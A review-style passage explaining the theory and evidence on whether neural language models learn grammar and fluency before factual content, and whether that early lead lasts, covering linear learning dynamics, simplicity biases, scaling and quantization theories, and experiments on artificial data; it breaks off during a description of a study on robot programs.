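# Do neural networks learn surface patterns before meaning, and does the early lead of presentation last?

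## What surface and substance mean, and how the order of learning is measured

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. The large ones behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which calculate their output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and different abilities appear at different stages of training. In the usual account, word frequencies and common short phrases come first, grammar soon after, and most factual knowledge and multi-step reasoning much later, though some measurements do not fit this order. This raises the question of whether good presentation (grammar, fluency, style, layout) stays ahead of correct content permanently or only for a while.

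The answer matters wherever people approve a model's output by how it reads. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, describe the common fallacy that whoever is good at language must also be good at thinking. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reproduces an answer from a small model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then calls it the country's largest city, puts it on the northern coast and gives it over three million inhabitants. Canberra lies inland in the south-east and has about half a million. The English is faultless, so a reader who does not know Australia would see no sign of the errors. Such readers' judgments can also affect training. Developers train assistants on pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by a person (Jurafsky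 and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). If models learn to write fluently before they learn to be accurate, some accepted answers may be wrong, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

### How a language model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the model takes in the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The text itself shows which token really came next, so nobody has to label anything. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

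loss = −ln p(true next token)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it gives one half, and 6.9 when it gives one in a thousand, so one can read the loss as surprise. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 at every position.

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the average loss over a batch of text. The training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, then moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment is one step, and a training run may take hundreds of thousands of steps. The procedure does not separate kinds of knowledge, so errors in arithmetic, literary history and comma placement all count toward the same average loss. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of the first two: "The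 square root of 4 is 2" and a sentence naming Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*.

This first and longest stage is pretraining. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, human judgements or answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run from end to end. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens of selected text strengthened mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion more taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training had three parts: imitating good answers, learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is trained towards those that score higher. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training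 about nine.

The team also released its checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Anyone can give the same test to many checkpoints to see the order in which the model learned. The spacing between checkpoints limits which changes a study can detect. Pythia, a family of models made for this kind of research, has 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten between step 1 and step 512, then one every thousand steps up to 143,000. Another model, SmolLM3, has one about every 94 billion tokens, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026). In the model used in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Checkpoints spaced like SmolLM3's would be too far apart to track a change like that.

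### One sentence, three models

The simplest language models need no neural network. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next one from the n−1 before it, using counts. For a bigram model (n = 2) the estimate is

p(word | previous word) = count(previous word, word) / count(previous word)

In an earlier draft of their book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with the sentences "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores previous words and predicts each word by its overall frequency.

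The table below shows invented probabilities for how three models complete "The capital of Australia is". Words outside the table share the remaining probability.

| Next word | Unigram model | Bigram model | Model that knows the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Sydney | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.03 |
| Canberra | 0.000005 | 0.00003 | 0.80 |
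| Loss if the text continues "Canberra" | 12.2 | 10.4 | 0.2 |

The unigram model has learned that "the" and "of" are common English words, but it gives the same probabilities after any opening. After "The capital of Australia is", it therefore gives "of" a higher probability than most words that could really come next. The bigram model does better on grammar. It has counted what follows "is", so it lowers the probability of "of" and raises that of "a". But it uses only the word "is", so its probabilities would be identical after "The capital of Canada is" or "My bicycle is", however much more text it counted. Only the model in the last column uses the word "Australia", and it still gives "a" a little probability, since the sentence might go on "a planned city".

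Somewhat longer n-grams produce text that is fluent over short stretches. Mahowald and colleagues give an example from a 3-gram model built from *Moby Dick*, which begins "The meaning of life is gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". Each group of three words could plausibly have been written by Melville.

### Formal and functional competence

Surface statistics are regularities that a model can use without understanding what the text is about: word frequency, common sequences, grammar and style. Substance is whether the content is right, including whether its facts are true, its reasoning is valid and its programs do what the user asked for. A related distinction, from Mahowald and colleagues, is now a standard way to group tests.

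*Formal competence* is command of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that English allows "a beautiful five days" but not "a days". *Functional competence* is the use of language to get things done in the world, and it draws on abilities not specific to language. Of these, Mahowald and colleagues single out formal reasoning, world knowledge, tracking a situation as a story unfolds, and social reasoning. They judged that models up to GPT-4 had close to human-level formal competence in English but that their functional competence was still patchy.

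Formal competence goes well beyond bigrams. A bigram model can give "keys are" a higher probability than "keys is". But in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", the word before the verb is "cabinet", and the plural subject is six words further back. Choosing "are" there requires something like a grasp of sentence structure, though it doesn't require knowing what keys are.

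The case for the distinction comes from the human brain. Some people with global aphasia, who have only a few words left, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can go on speaking while losing knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. So in humans, either language or other mental abilities can be impaired while the other is spared. The evidence inside language models is mixed. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that suffice for a given task, using five formal and five functional tasks. Formal circuits shared little with functional ones, but they also shared little with each other, which counts against a single language region of the kind brain researchers describe. But a circuit found for one formal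 task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Given these mixed results, it is safer to use the distinction to sort tests than to claim that models have separate mechanisms for the two.

### Where the line blurs

Mahowald and colleagues split meaning between formal and functional competence. They count word meanings and how they combine as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. Knowing that "Canberra" names a place, and so fits after "The capital of Australia is", would presumably be formal competence, while knowing that Canberra is the capital is functional.

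Even the choice between "the" and "a" can involve both surface and substance. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) give the example of a mother who says "I'll make you a gate" and a child who answers "Found a gate". "Found the gate" would be just as grammatical but odd. They tested 45 models on recorded conversations with two-year-olds. They checked whether each model combined both articles freely with nouns, and whether it switched between the articles across speakers about as often as people do. A test of grammaticality alone would miss a failure on the second check. Two models trained on vastly more text than a child hears passed both checks, but no model trained on roughly a child's amount of language did.

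A more awkward problem is that a frequent fact can be stored as a word sequence. "Capital of Australia is Canberra" is five words long, so a 5-gram model with a big enough corpus would complete it correctly by lookup. The same lookup would not help with the question of where the Australian parliament sits. In *Infini-gram* (2024), lookup using n-grams of no fixed length gave the actual next token in human-written text a probability above one half 47% of the time.

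Loose association can also look like knowledge. Suppose a fourth model has learned only that "Sydney" appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. It might give Sydney 0.5 and Canberra 0.2, and the finished sentence would be grammatical and on topic but false. Real models make this mistake. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models answered "Toronto" for the capital of Canada.

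They test for such associations by inserting a "not". A model that has learned the fact should give "Paris" a much higher probability after "The capital city of France is" than after "The capital city of France is not", while a model that has merely linked the words will give it about the same probability after both. They then trained existing models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. After training on plain statements of each fact in ten wordings, one model (LLaMA 3 8B) correctly answered 100% of simple questions but only 38.8% of questions that joined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. It also gave the correct completion about the same probability with and without the "not". When the training text conveyed the same facts only indirectly, the model scored 100% on simple questions and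 92.5% on joined ones. Real pretraining presents common facts in far more variety than ten templates, so these results are stronger evidence about facts seen in few wordings than about common facts like the capital of France. Still, a correct answer to a simple question does not show whether the model learned the fact or only linked the words.

A model also does not always learn a fact at a single moment. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model, using six formats that included sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. In 47.9% of cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was already competent at another, it did not retrieve the fact in the second format when it should have. The point at which a model appears to learn a fact therefore depends partly on the format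 of the test.

### Four ways for presentation to lead

The claim that presentation leads substance can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Whether presentation *starts earlier* is usually measured by the emergence point, the first checkpoint at which a model's score on a task passes a set threshold. The choice of threshold can change the order. The standard test for grammar is the minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences with only one of them acceptable, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, passed 80% of minimal pairs within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief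 stories, in which a character does not know that someone has moved an object. Grammar came first even though its threshold was stricter.

Presentation may be *nearer its ceiling* at a given moment. Raw scores mislead here, because guessing earns 50% on minimal pairs and 25% on four-option questions. A fairer figure is the share of the possible gain already made:

(score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

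Suppose a model's scores at four checkpoints are 50, 80, 84 and 85% on minimal pairs, and 25, 27, 45 and 65% on four-option factual questions (these numbers are invented). If the ceiling is the model's own final score, then at the second checkpoint grammar has made 86% of its gain and facts 5%. At the last checkpoint both are at 100% by definition, so the gap can seem to have closed. Against a perfect score, grammar would be at 70% and facts at 53%. This choice affected the results of *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compared the order in which 91 small tasks emerged in different models. The orders agreed well (an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) when emergence meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but the agreement did not hold when it meant reaching a share of each model's own best.

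Presentation may *improve faster*. In the invented scores, grammar at first gains 30 points while facts gain 2. Between the last two checkpoints, grammar gains 1 point and facts gain 20. Substance is then improving faster, but presentation is still nearer its ceiling, so someone who measured only late in training could report either as the leader.

Finally, presentation may *win when the two conflict*, regardless of which was learned first. The test is an input on which surface cues favour one answer and the facts favour another. For example, "Sydney" may be more closely associated with "Australia", but "Canberra" is the correct capital. A fully trained model with excellent grammar and wide knowledge might still choose the more familiar word, even if its grammar and factual knowledge had emerged at the same checkpoint.

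## Theory: why simple and frequent patterns are learned first

Researchers have two main explanations for why a network learns some things before others. The first is based on gradient descent. If a network's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) start out small, training picks up strong, simple patterns faster than weak or complicated ones. The second is based on the text. Some regularities appear in nearly every sentence and others once in many millions of words, and a network needs enough examples of a regularity to learn it. The explanations overlap, but they suggest different answers about whether the patterns learned later ever catch up.

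### A network simple enough to solve

The clearest derivation comes from a network too simple for practical use. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a linear network with two layers of weights. The network multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by a second, without the nonlinear step that real networks have in between. A single table could compute the same output, but two tables learn differently from one, and the mathematics of how they learn is manageable.

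Such a network has to learn how its inputs correlate with the correct outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s, which is larger when the link is more consistent or occurs in more examples. If the task is to list the features of living things, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

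Under convenient starting conditions the patterns do not interfere with one another, so one can follow each separately. The network represents a pattern with two numbers, b in the first layer and c in the second, and its current estimate of the pattern is the product a = bc. Gradient descent on the squared error ½(s − bc)² changes the two numbers at these rates:

db/dt = c(s − bc)

dc/dt = b(s − bc)

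Each layer's rate of change contains the other layer's number as a factor. If b and c are equal, which is a reasonable approximation when both start near zero, the product rule gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

So a pattern grows in proportion to how much of it the network already has (a) and how much is missing (s − a). Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The exact solution, from a starting value a₀, is

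a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

The table shows a pattern of strength 4 and one of strength 1, both starting from a = 0.01. The unit of time depends on the learning rate.

| Time | Share learned, s = 4 | Share learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 36% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At time 1, a test of the network would show the strong pattern almost fully learned and the weak one almost absent. At time 5, a test would hardly show which was learned first. The strong pattern is half learned at time 0.75 and the weak one at time 2.3, so the weak one takes about three times as long. As the starting values shrink, the ratio of these times approaches four, because learning time is proportional to 1/s apart from a slowly changing logarithm.

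In a two-layer network, the ordering by strength comes from the way the layers multiply each other, as well as from the data. For one-layer networks, a formula in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) implies that every pattern is learned at the same relative speed if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Starting from zero, a strong pattern and a weak one would both be 63% learned at time 1.

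Real networks are not linear, so Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear one. A branching tree generated 1,000 features for each of the task's 32 items, so items on nearby branches shared more features. The network learned the patterns in the predicted order and along similar S-shaped curves, but somewhat later than predicted. Saxe and colleagues warn that such a close match probably depends on the task.

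The derivation doesn't require strong patterns to be superficial. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes how researchers have used the same theory to model the development of children's concepts, in which broad categories separate before finer ones. The difference between a plant and an animal is one of meaning. So the theory predicts that networks learn presentation first only where its patterns are stronger in the training data. This is often true of text, where articles and verb endings appear constantly and the capital of Australia is seldom mentioned.

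### Plateaus and sudden drops

In many small networks, the loss stays flat for a while, drops sharply, then goes flat again. During a flat stretch, the network is near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero but moving in some directions would still lower it. The slope is very small near this point, so the loss falls very slowly at first.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why a network would visit these points in order of complexity. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit (one element between input and output) has found the best solution it can. If we copy that solution into a network with two hidden units and set the second unit's weights to zero, the slope is still zero. The narrow network's best solution is therefore a resting place in the wider one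 too, usually a saddle. Every wide network contains a nested series of such points. Starting from small weights, training tends to move from one to the next, bringing one or a few more units into use each time.

In this account, a network is simpler when it uses fewer units. What counts as a unit depends on the network's design. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, a unit could be an attention head, which brings in information from other positions in the text.

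Why units join one at a time also depends on the network's design. In linear networks, the cause is the difference in pattern strength derived above. In the simplified attention models that Zhang, Saxe and Latham studied, it is the difference in the heads' random starting values. Each head grows roughly in proportion to the square of its current size. If dv/dt = v², a head that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a head that started at 0.005 has only reached about 0.01. The twofold difference has become about a hundredfold, so the second head learns later even if its pattern is equally strong. Their simulations support this explanation. When they made all the patterns equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention model kept its plateaus, though they were shorter.

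Two 2026 results extend parts of this to networks closer to real ones. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deep networks with a common nonlinear step. They proved that on the best route away from near-zero weights, one direction dominates in the deeper layers, where it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other in layer ℓ, or at least twice as strong in layer 16. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model with attention and small starting weights. The attention weights stay close to zero while a very simple structure forms quickly in the other weights. A standard transformer in that state gives all earlier tokens about equal influence, so it could not yet pick out "Australia" as the word that matters in "The capital of Australia is".

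### The constant answer

Many networks begin with something even simpler than one strong pattern, which is to give the same output for every input. Rubruck and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution, the fixed output with the lowest average error. It is the average of the correct outputs for squared error, and the overall frequency of each token for a language model's loss, as in a unigram model.

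Rubruck and colleagues proved that linear networks with bias terms learn this solution first on certain symmetrical datasets. A bias term is an adjustable constant that works like an extra input always equal to 1. It strengthens the pattern that all examples share, and networks learn stronger patterns faster. The researchers saw the same early phase in image-recognition networks and in people who spent three days learning to categorise. Networks without bias terms also went through it when their inputs had enough in common. None of these experiments involved language models, but the mechanism requires little more than a pattern shared across examples.

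### Averages first, then combinations

Statisticians describe data by its moments. First-order moments are averages, such as the average brightness of each pixel in a set of pictures. Second-order moments describe how pairs of pixels vary together, third-order moments do the same for three pixels, and so on. The distributional simplicity bias is networks' tendency to use low-order moments before higher-order ones.

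*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) first demonstrates this in a single artificial neuron that sorted points into two classes. One neuron can only draw a straight boundary, so what it computes cannot become more complex, but its boundary still moved in stages. The boundary depended first on the difference between the averages of the two classes, then also on how widely each class was spread in each direction, and then on the higher-order shape of the data.

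Refinetti and colleagues then made three increasingly faithful imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The crudest consisted of random images that matched only the averages and pairwise correlations of each class. An image generator made the second set, and a more capable generator made the third. They trained the same network from the same starting weights on each imitation and tested it on real photographs. With the crudest set, it performed as well as a network trained on real photographs for about 50 steps. With the second and third sets, it did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

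Equal scores do not prove that two networks use the same information, though. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design: they trained on real images and tested on altered ones. They also offered a reason for the order, based on a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of successively finer corrections. For a single input with average μ, the expansion is

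average loss = L(μ) + (1/2)·L″(μ)·M₂ + (1/6)·L‴(μ)·M₃ + …

L is the loss as a function of the input, L″ and L‴ are its second and third derivatives at the average, and M₂ and M₃ are the second and third moments around the average. The divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24, 120), so the later terms contribute little in an untrained network with moderate derivatives. The largest reductions in loss therefore come from the early terms at first, and the later terms become important as training enlarges the derivatives. Belrose and colleagues present this as an intuition, and it depends on their assumption that the derivatives are well behaved at the start.

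A theorem by Belrose and colleagues extends this idea to text. Each word is represented as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to that word. Over many sentences, the average of the entry for "the sixth word is *Canberra*" is how often that is true. The product of this entry and the entry for "the fifth word is *is*" equals 1 only when both are true, so its average is the frequency of the pair. Belrose and colleagues proved that every moment of text in this form is an n-gram frequency, if one also counts sequences with gaps such as "the … dog", and that every n-gram frequency is a moment. The bias therefore predicts that networks learn word frequencies first, then pairs, then longer sequences. The early checkpoints of the Pythia language models followed that order for single words and pairs.

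Belrose and colleagues ran two kinds of test on images. In one, they grafted the statistics of one class onto pictures of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. Their example of a mild edit gives a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel values of goldfish pictures. The grass is a little darker and the fur reddish, but the picture still clearly shows a dog. A network that relies on low-order statistics should name the grafted class. With ten classes, guessing would produce that answer 10% of the time, and a network that recognised the original object would give it much less often. When the researchers grafted both averages and pairwise correlations, one network named the grafted class for more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images after about 1,000 training steps. That is a large effect, although even at its peak the network assigned most images to other classes.

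In the other test, Belrose and colleagues generated random images that preserved only each class's low-order statistics, either its averages alone or its averages and correlations. The CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like cats or ships to a person, but partly trained networks classified them well above chance. On some datasets, some networks early in training did better on images with independently random pixels than on real ones. Accuracy peaked earlier on images that preserved only averages than on those that also preserved correlations, as the theory predicts.

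Both effects faded by the end of training, after about 65,000 steps, when accuracy on the artificial images was often below chance. The main exceptions were handwritten digits and simple pictures of clothing, where averages and correlations are probably enough to draw a recognisable object. For photographs, at least, the networks relied on low-order statistics only temporarily.

### More text makes longer-range patterns visible

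The second explanation concerns how much text a learner needs to distinguish a pattern from chance. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, invented languages for which they could calculate this amount. A sentence begins as one hidden symbol. Rules replace each symbol with two new ones, and after three rounds there are eight visible tokens. Each symbol has m alternative expansions, chosen at random. This simplifies real grammar, in which sentences divide into phrases and phrases into words. The network receives only the tokens and has to predict the last one.

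Two tokens with the same hidden parent are strongly correlated. If their nearest common ancestor is higher up, the correlation is weaker, because every random choice of rule along the way blurs it. A limited sample also contains accidental correlations, with a typical size proportional to 1/√P for P training sentences. Real correlations smaller than that are lost in the noise. The number of sentences needed to detect a correlation that passes through level ℓ of the tree is therefore

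P(ℓ) ∝ v·m^(2ℓ−1)

where v is the number of different symbols at each level. With v = 32 and m = 8, values that Cagnetta and Wyart used, this comes to 256 sentences for the first level, about 16,000 for the second and about a million for the third, up to a constant factor. Each further level costs 64 times as much text.

Transformers trained on this language improved in steps near the predicted training-set sizes. With only the three tokens before the missing one as input, they made only the first two steps. Other networks, trained on a four-level language, also appeared to recover the hidden symbols. Past the relevant threshold, their internal state hardly changed when Cagnetta and Wyart swapped one expansion of a hidden symbol for another. A network that represents interchangeable sequences alike can combine the evidence from them, so it needs less text to learn from long contexts than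 a table of n-gram counts does. The table counts each sequence separately and needs exponentially more text as sequences lengthen.

Cagnetta and Wyart then looked for the same effect in models that processed Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles one character at a time. As they predicted, models trained on small amounts of text did not benefit from long contexts. For Shakespeare, the amount of training text needed to make full use of a context grew roughly as the context's length to the power 2.8, so doubling the context required about seven times as much text.

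In the invented languages, unlike real ones, all trees have the same shape and no sentence is ambiguous. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, relaxed both conditions. Symbols could expand into two or three parts, so the network also had to work out where each phrase began and ended. Networks still learned from correlations within short stretches of text, and they needed about as much data as the theory predicted. However, the networks' task was to name the symbol at the top of the tree, which is easier to analyse than predicting the next token.

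### Scaling laws from the statistics of text

A scaling law describes how the loss falls as a model gets more data or parameters. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted one from two properties of text. The first, γ, describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as one reads more of the preceding text. The second, β, describes how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. By the argument about noise, the usable context grows with the amount of training text P as P^(1/(2β)), and the part of the loss that more text could still remove shrinks as

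P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times more text should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and cut the removable loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Small transformers of two designs had learning curves consistent with these predictions, even though the researchers had not adjusted any number to fit the curves.

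They also found that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, loss approached its floor faster than overall loss fell. Once the model could use a given range of context, it soon learned most of the patterns within it, and further progress came mainly from longer ranges. This fits well with the idea that models learn short-range patterns first and then have little left to gain from them. However, the tests only reached contexts of a few tens of tokens, enough for a few sentences, while current models read well over 100,000.

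Each point on these curves comes from a separate model trained on a different amount of text, so the curves do not directly show what a single model learns from one checkpoint to the next. Changes between checkpoints should be similar in pretraining that passes over its text about once, since the amount of text seen grows with every step. Range is also different from meaning. In "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", the verb depends on a noun seven words back, while in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the decisive word is only two words back. If range alone determined the order of learning, the model would learn the fact before the grammar. If it does not, the likely reason is frequency, since subjects and verbs agree in almost every sentence and few sentences mention Canberra.

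### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on frequency alone. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be one fact, one grammatical habit or one procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. The model either has it or does not. Ranked from most to least used, the k-th quantum is relevant to a share of predictions proportional to

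k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how fast usefulness declines. With α = 1, the quantum ranked 1,000 comes up a hundred times less often than the one ranked 100.

Suppose a model needs to meet a quantum τ times before it learns it. In D training examples, the k-th quantum comes up about D·k^−(α+1) times, leaving out a constant. The last one learned, number n, is the one that comes up just τ times. Solving for n gives

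n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 1 the exponent is one half, so a hundred times more text yields ten times more skills. Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 100. A grammatical pattern that applies once every ten tokens is then learned after 1,000 tokens, while a fact that comes up once every hundred million tokens takes ten billion.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to say whether three particular bits out of a hundred contained an odd number of ones. All subtasks were equally difficult, and only their frequency varied. The network learned them roughly from most to least frequent. The error on each subtask dropped fairly suddenly, but the average error across subtasks fell smoothly. So frequency alone can produce an order of learning, even when no subtask is simpler than another.

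Evidence from real language models is weaker. Across the Pythia models, loss fell with model size at a rate that gave α ≈ 0.083. Michaud and colleagues then grouped a small model's correct predictions by the weights involved, to roughly identify its quanta. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

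### Does the late material catch up?

The linear network eventually learns every pattern with nonzero strength, so the lead of the strong patterns is temporary. However, a pattern a thousand times weaker takes about a thousand times longer to learn, which may be longer than anyone trains. Belrose and colleagues' image tests fit the prediction that the lead ends.

In the quantization model, too, a network learns any particular skill if training goes on long enough, but there are always rarer skills left to learn. How much these matter depends heavily on α. After a model has learned the first million skills, the ones it still lacks account for less than one use in a million if α = 1, but about 30% of uses if α = 0.083, the value from Pythia. At that value, training on a hundred times more text brings about 70 times more skills but reduces the removable loss by only 30%, because the new skills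 are so seldom needed.

If most of grammar is near the top of the ranking and facts extend far down it, the model predicts that grammar will keep one kind of lead, staying closer to its ceiling than knowledge as a whole even while knowledge improves faster. The gap would close on a test of well-known facts but not on a test of obscure ones. Grammar has rare constructions too, so the division is not exact.

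The two explanations overlap, because a pattern that occurs more often contributes more to the correlations in the data, so frequency is part of what makes a pattern strong. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a skill might be inversely proportional to its frequency, which resembles the 1/s rule. If the data contained infinitely many patterns of decreasing strength, the linear network would also never run out of patterns to learn. The two explanations therefore differ on whether the early lead is permanent because they rest on different assumptions about whether the data has a limited number of things worth learning.

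The amount of data needed to learn deep structure may depend partly on what the network has to predict. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) returns to the invented languages with hidden trees. It estimates that a network predicting tokens needs m times more data for each further level, which is less than Cagnetta and Wyart's factor of m² but still exponential in depth. A network that instead predicts its own internal representations of other parts of the sentence can use each level it has learned to find the next. Lower levels still come first, but every level is about as easy to learn as the first. With v = 32, m = 8 and five levels, the paper's formulas give about eight million sentences for token prediction and about 16,000 for the alternative, ignoring constants and logarithms. Language models are trained to predict tokens, so the larger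 data requirement applies to them.

### How well the assumptions hold

Some of the simplifications in both explanations affect the answer. The linear derivation depends on small starting weights. If both patterns start at a = 0.5 instead of 0.01, then at time 1 the strong one is over 99% learned and the weak one is 88% learned, up from 7%. Larger starting weights therefore mostly remove the delay. In simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, raising the starting weights similarly shortened the plateaus, though at intermediate values the networks still went from simpler to more complex solutions. With large random starting weights, the stages generally disappear. Their analysis of training dynamics covers only two-layer networks, and they leave open how stages would arise across the many layers of a transformer.

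The arrangement of the weights also matters. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of a simplified attention model. One learns its task in a single drop in loss, while the other learns one component at a time, from largest to smallest. The paper also raises the concern that a model stuck too long at one saddle might finish training before it learns the more complex features. The delay would then be permanent for that model, even though theory predicts that it is temporary.

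The quantization model assumes that networks learn independent skills, called quanta, each either present or absent. Michaud and colleagues say that treating quanta as all-or-nothing is probably their riskiest assumption. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several sizes, not in the single jump expected if each token depended on one quantum. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, but say that learning may instead be smooth. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends their model, networks also learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

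Skills probably depend on one another too. Cagnetta and Wyart's networks could not learn the upper levels of a tree without the lower ones. Similarly, someone who cannot parse "the city where the Australian parliament sits" will not connect it with Canberra, however often the phrase appears. Such dependence would make networks learn substance later than its frequency alone implies. Learning one pattern can also keep a network from learning another. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks that could solve a task completely with a simple feature did not use equally reliable complex ones.

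Finally, the prediction that a network eventually learns every pattern assumes unlimited capacity. Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network with too few hidden units keeps only the strongest patterns, one per unit. Any other selection of patterns is unstable, so longer training does not add the weaker ones. The quantization model has a similar limit: if each skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and more text cannot raise that number. Michaud and colleagues point out that this is too rigid, since in practice larger networks also learn more from the same amount of text.

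## Experiments on artificial data where form and meaning can be separated

These predictions are hard to check on ordinary text, because form and meaning are mixed in it. A model may complete a sentence correctly by recalling a stored word sequence, and nobody can say exactly how well it would score if it knew no facts. Some researchers therefore create the training data themselves. They decide what counts as well-formed and correct, so they can calculate how well a model could score using form alone. They can also change one property of the data and train again to see whether that property causes the order of learning.

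### Robot programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs for Karel, a simulated robot from introductory programming courses. Karel moves around an 8-by-8 grid that contains obstacles and markers. The programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, showing the state before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which was six to ten commands long. The model was trained only to predict the next token, and the examples did not include the grids from partway through a program.

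Jin and Rinard then gave the model 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write a program for each. A program was correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. A program could therefore look just like those in the training data and still send the robot to the wrong square.

| Part of training | Variety of the programs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Low, with much repetition | About 10% |
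| Third quarter | Rises sharply | From 10% to 25% |
| Last quarter | Roughly constant | From 25% to 92.4% |

Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program for every test, a sequence of nine commands to pick up a marker.

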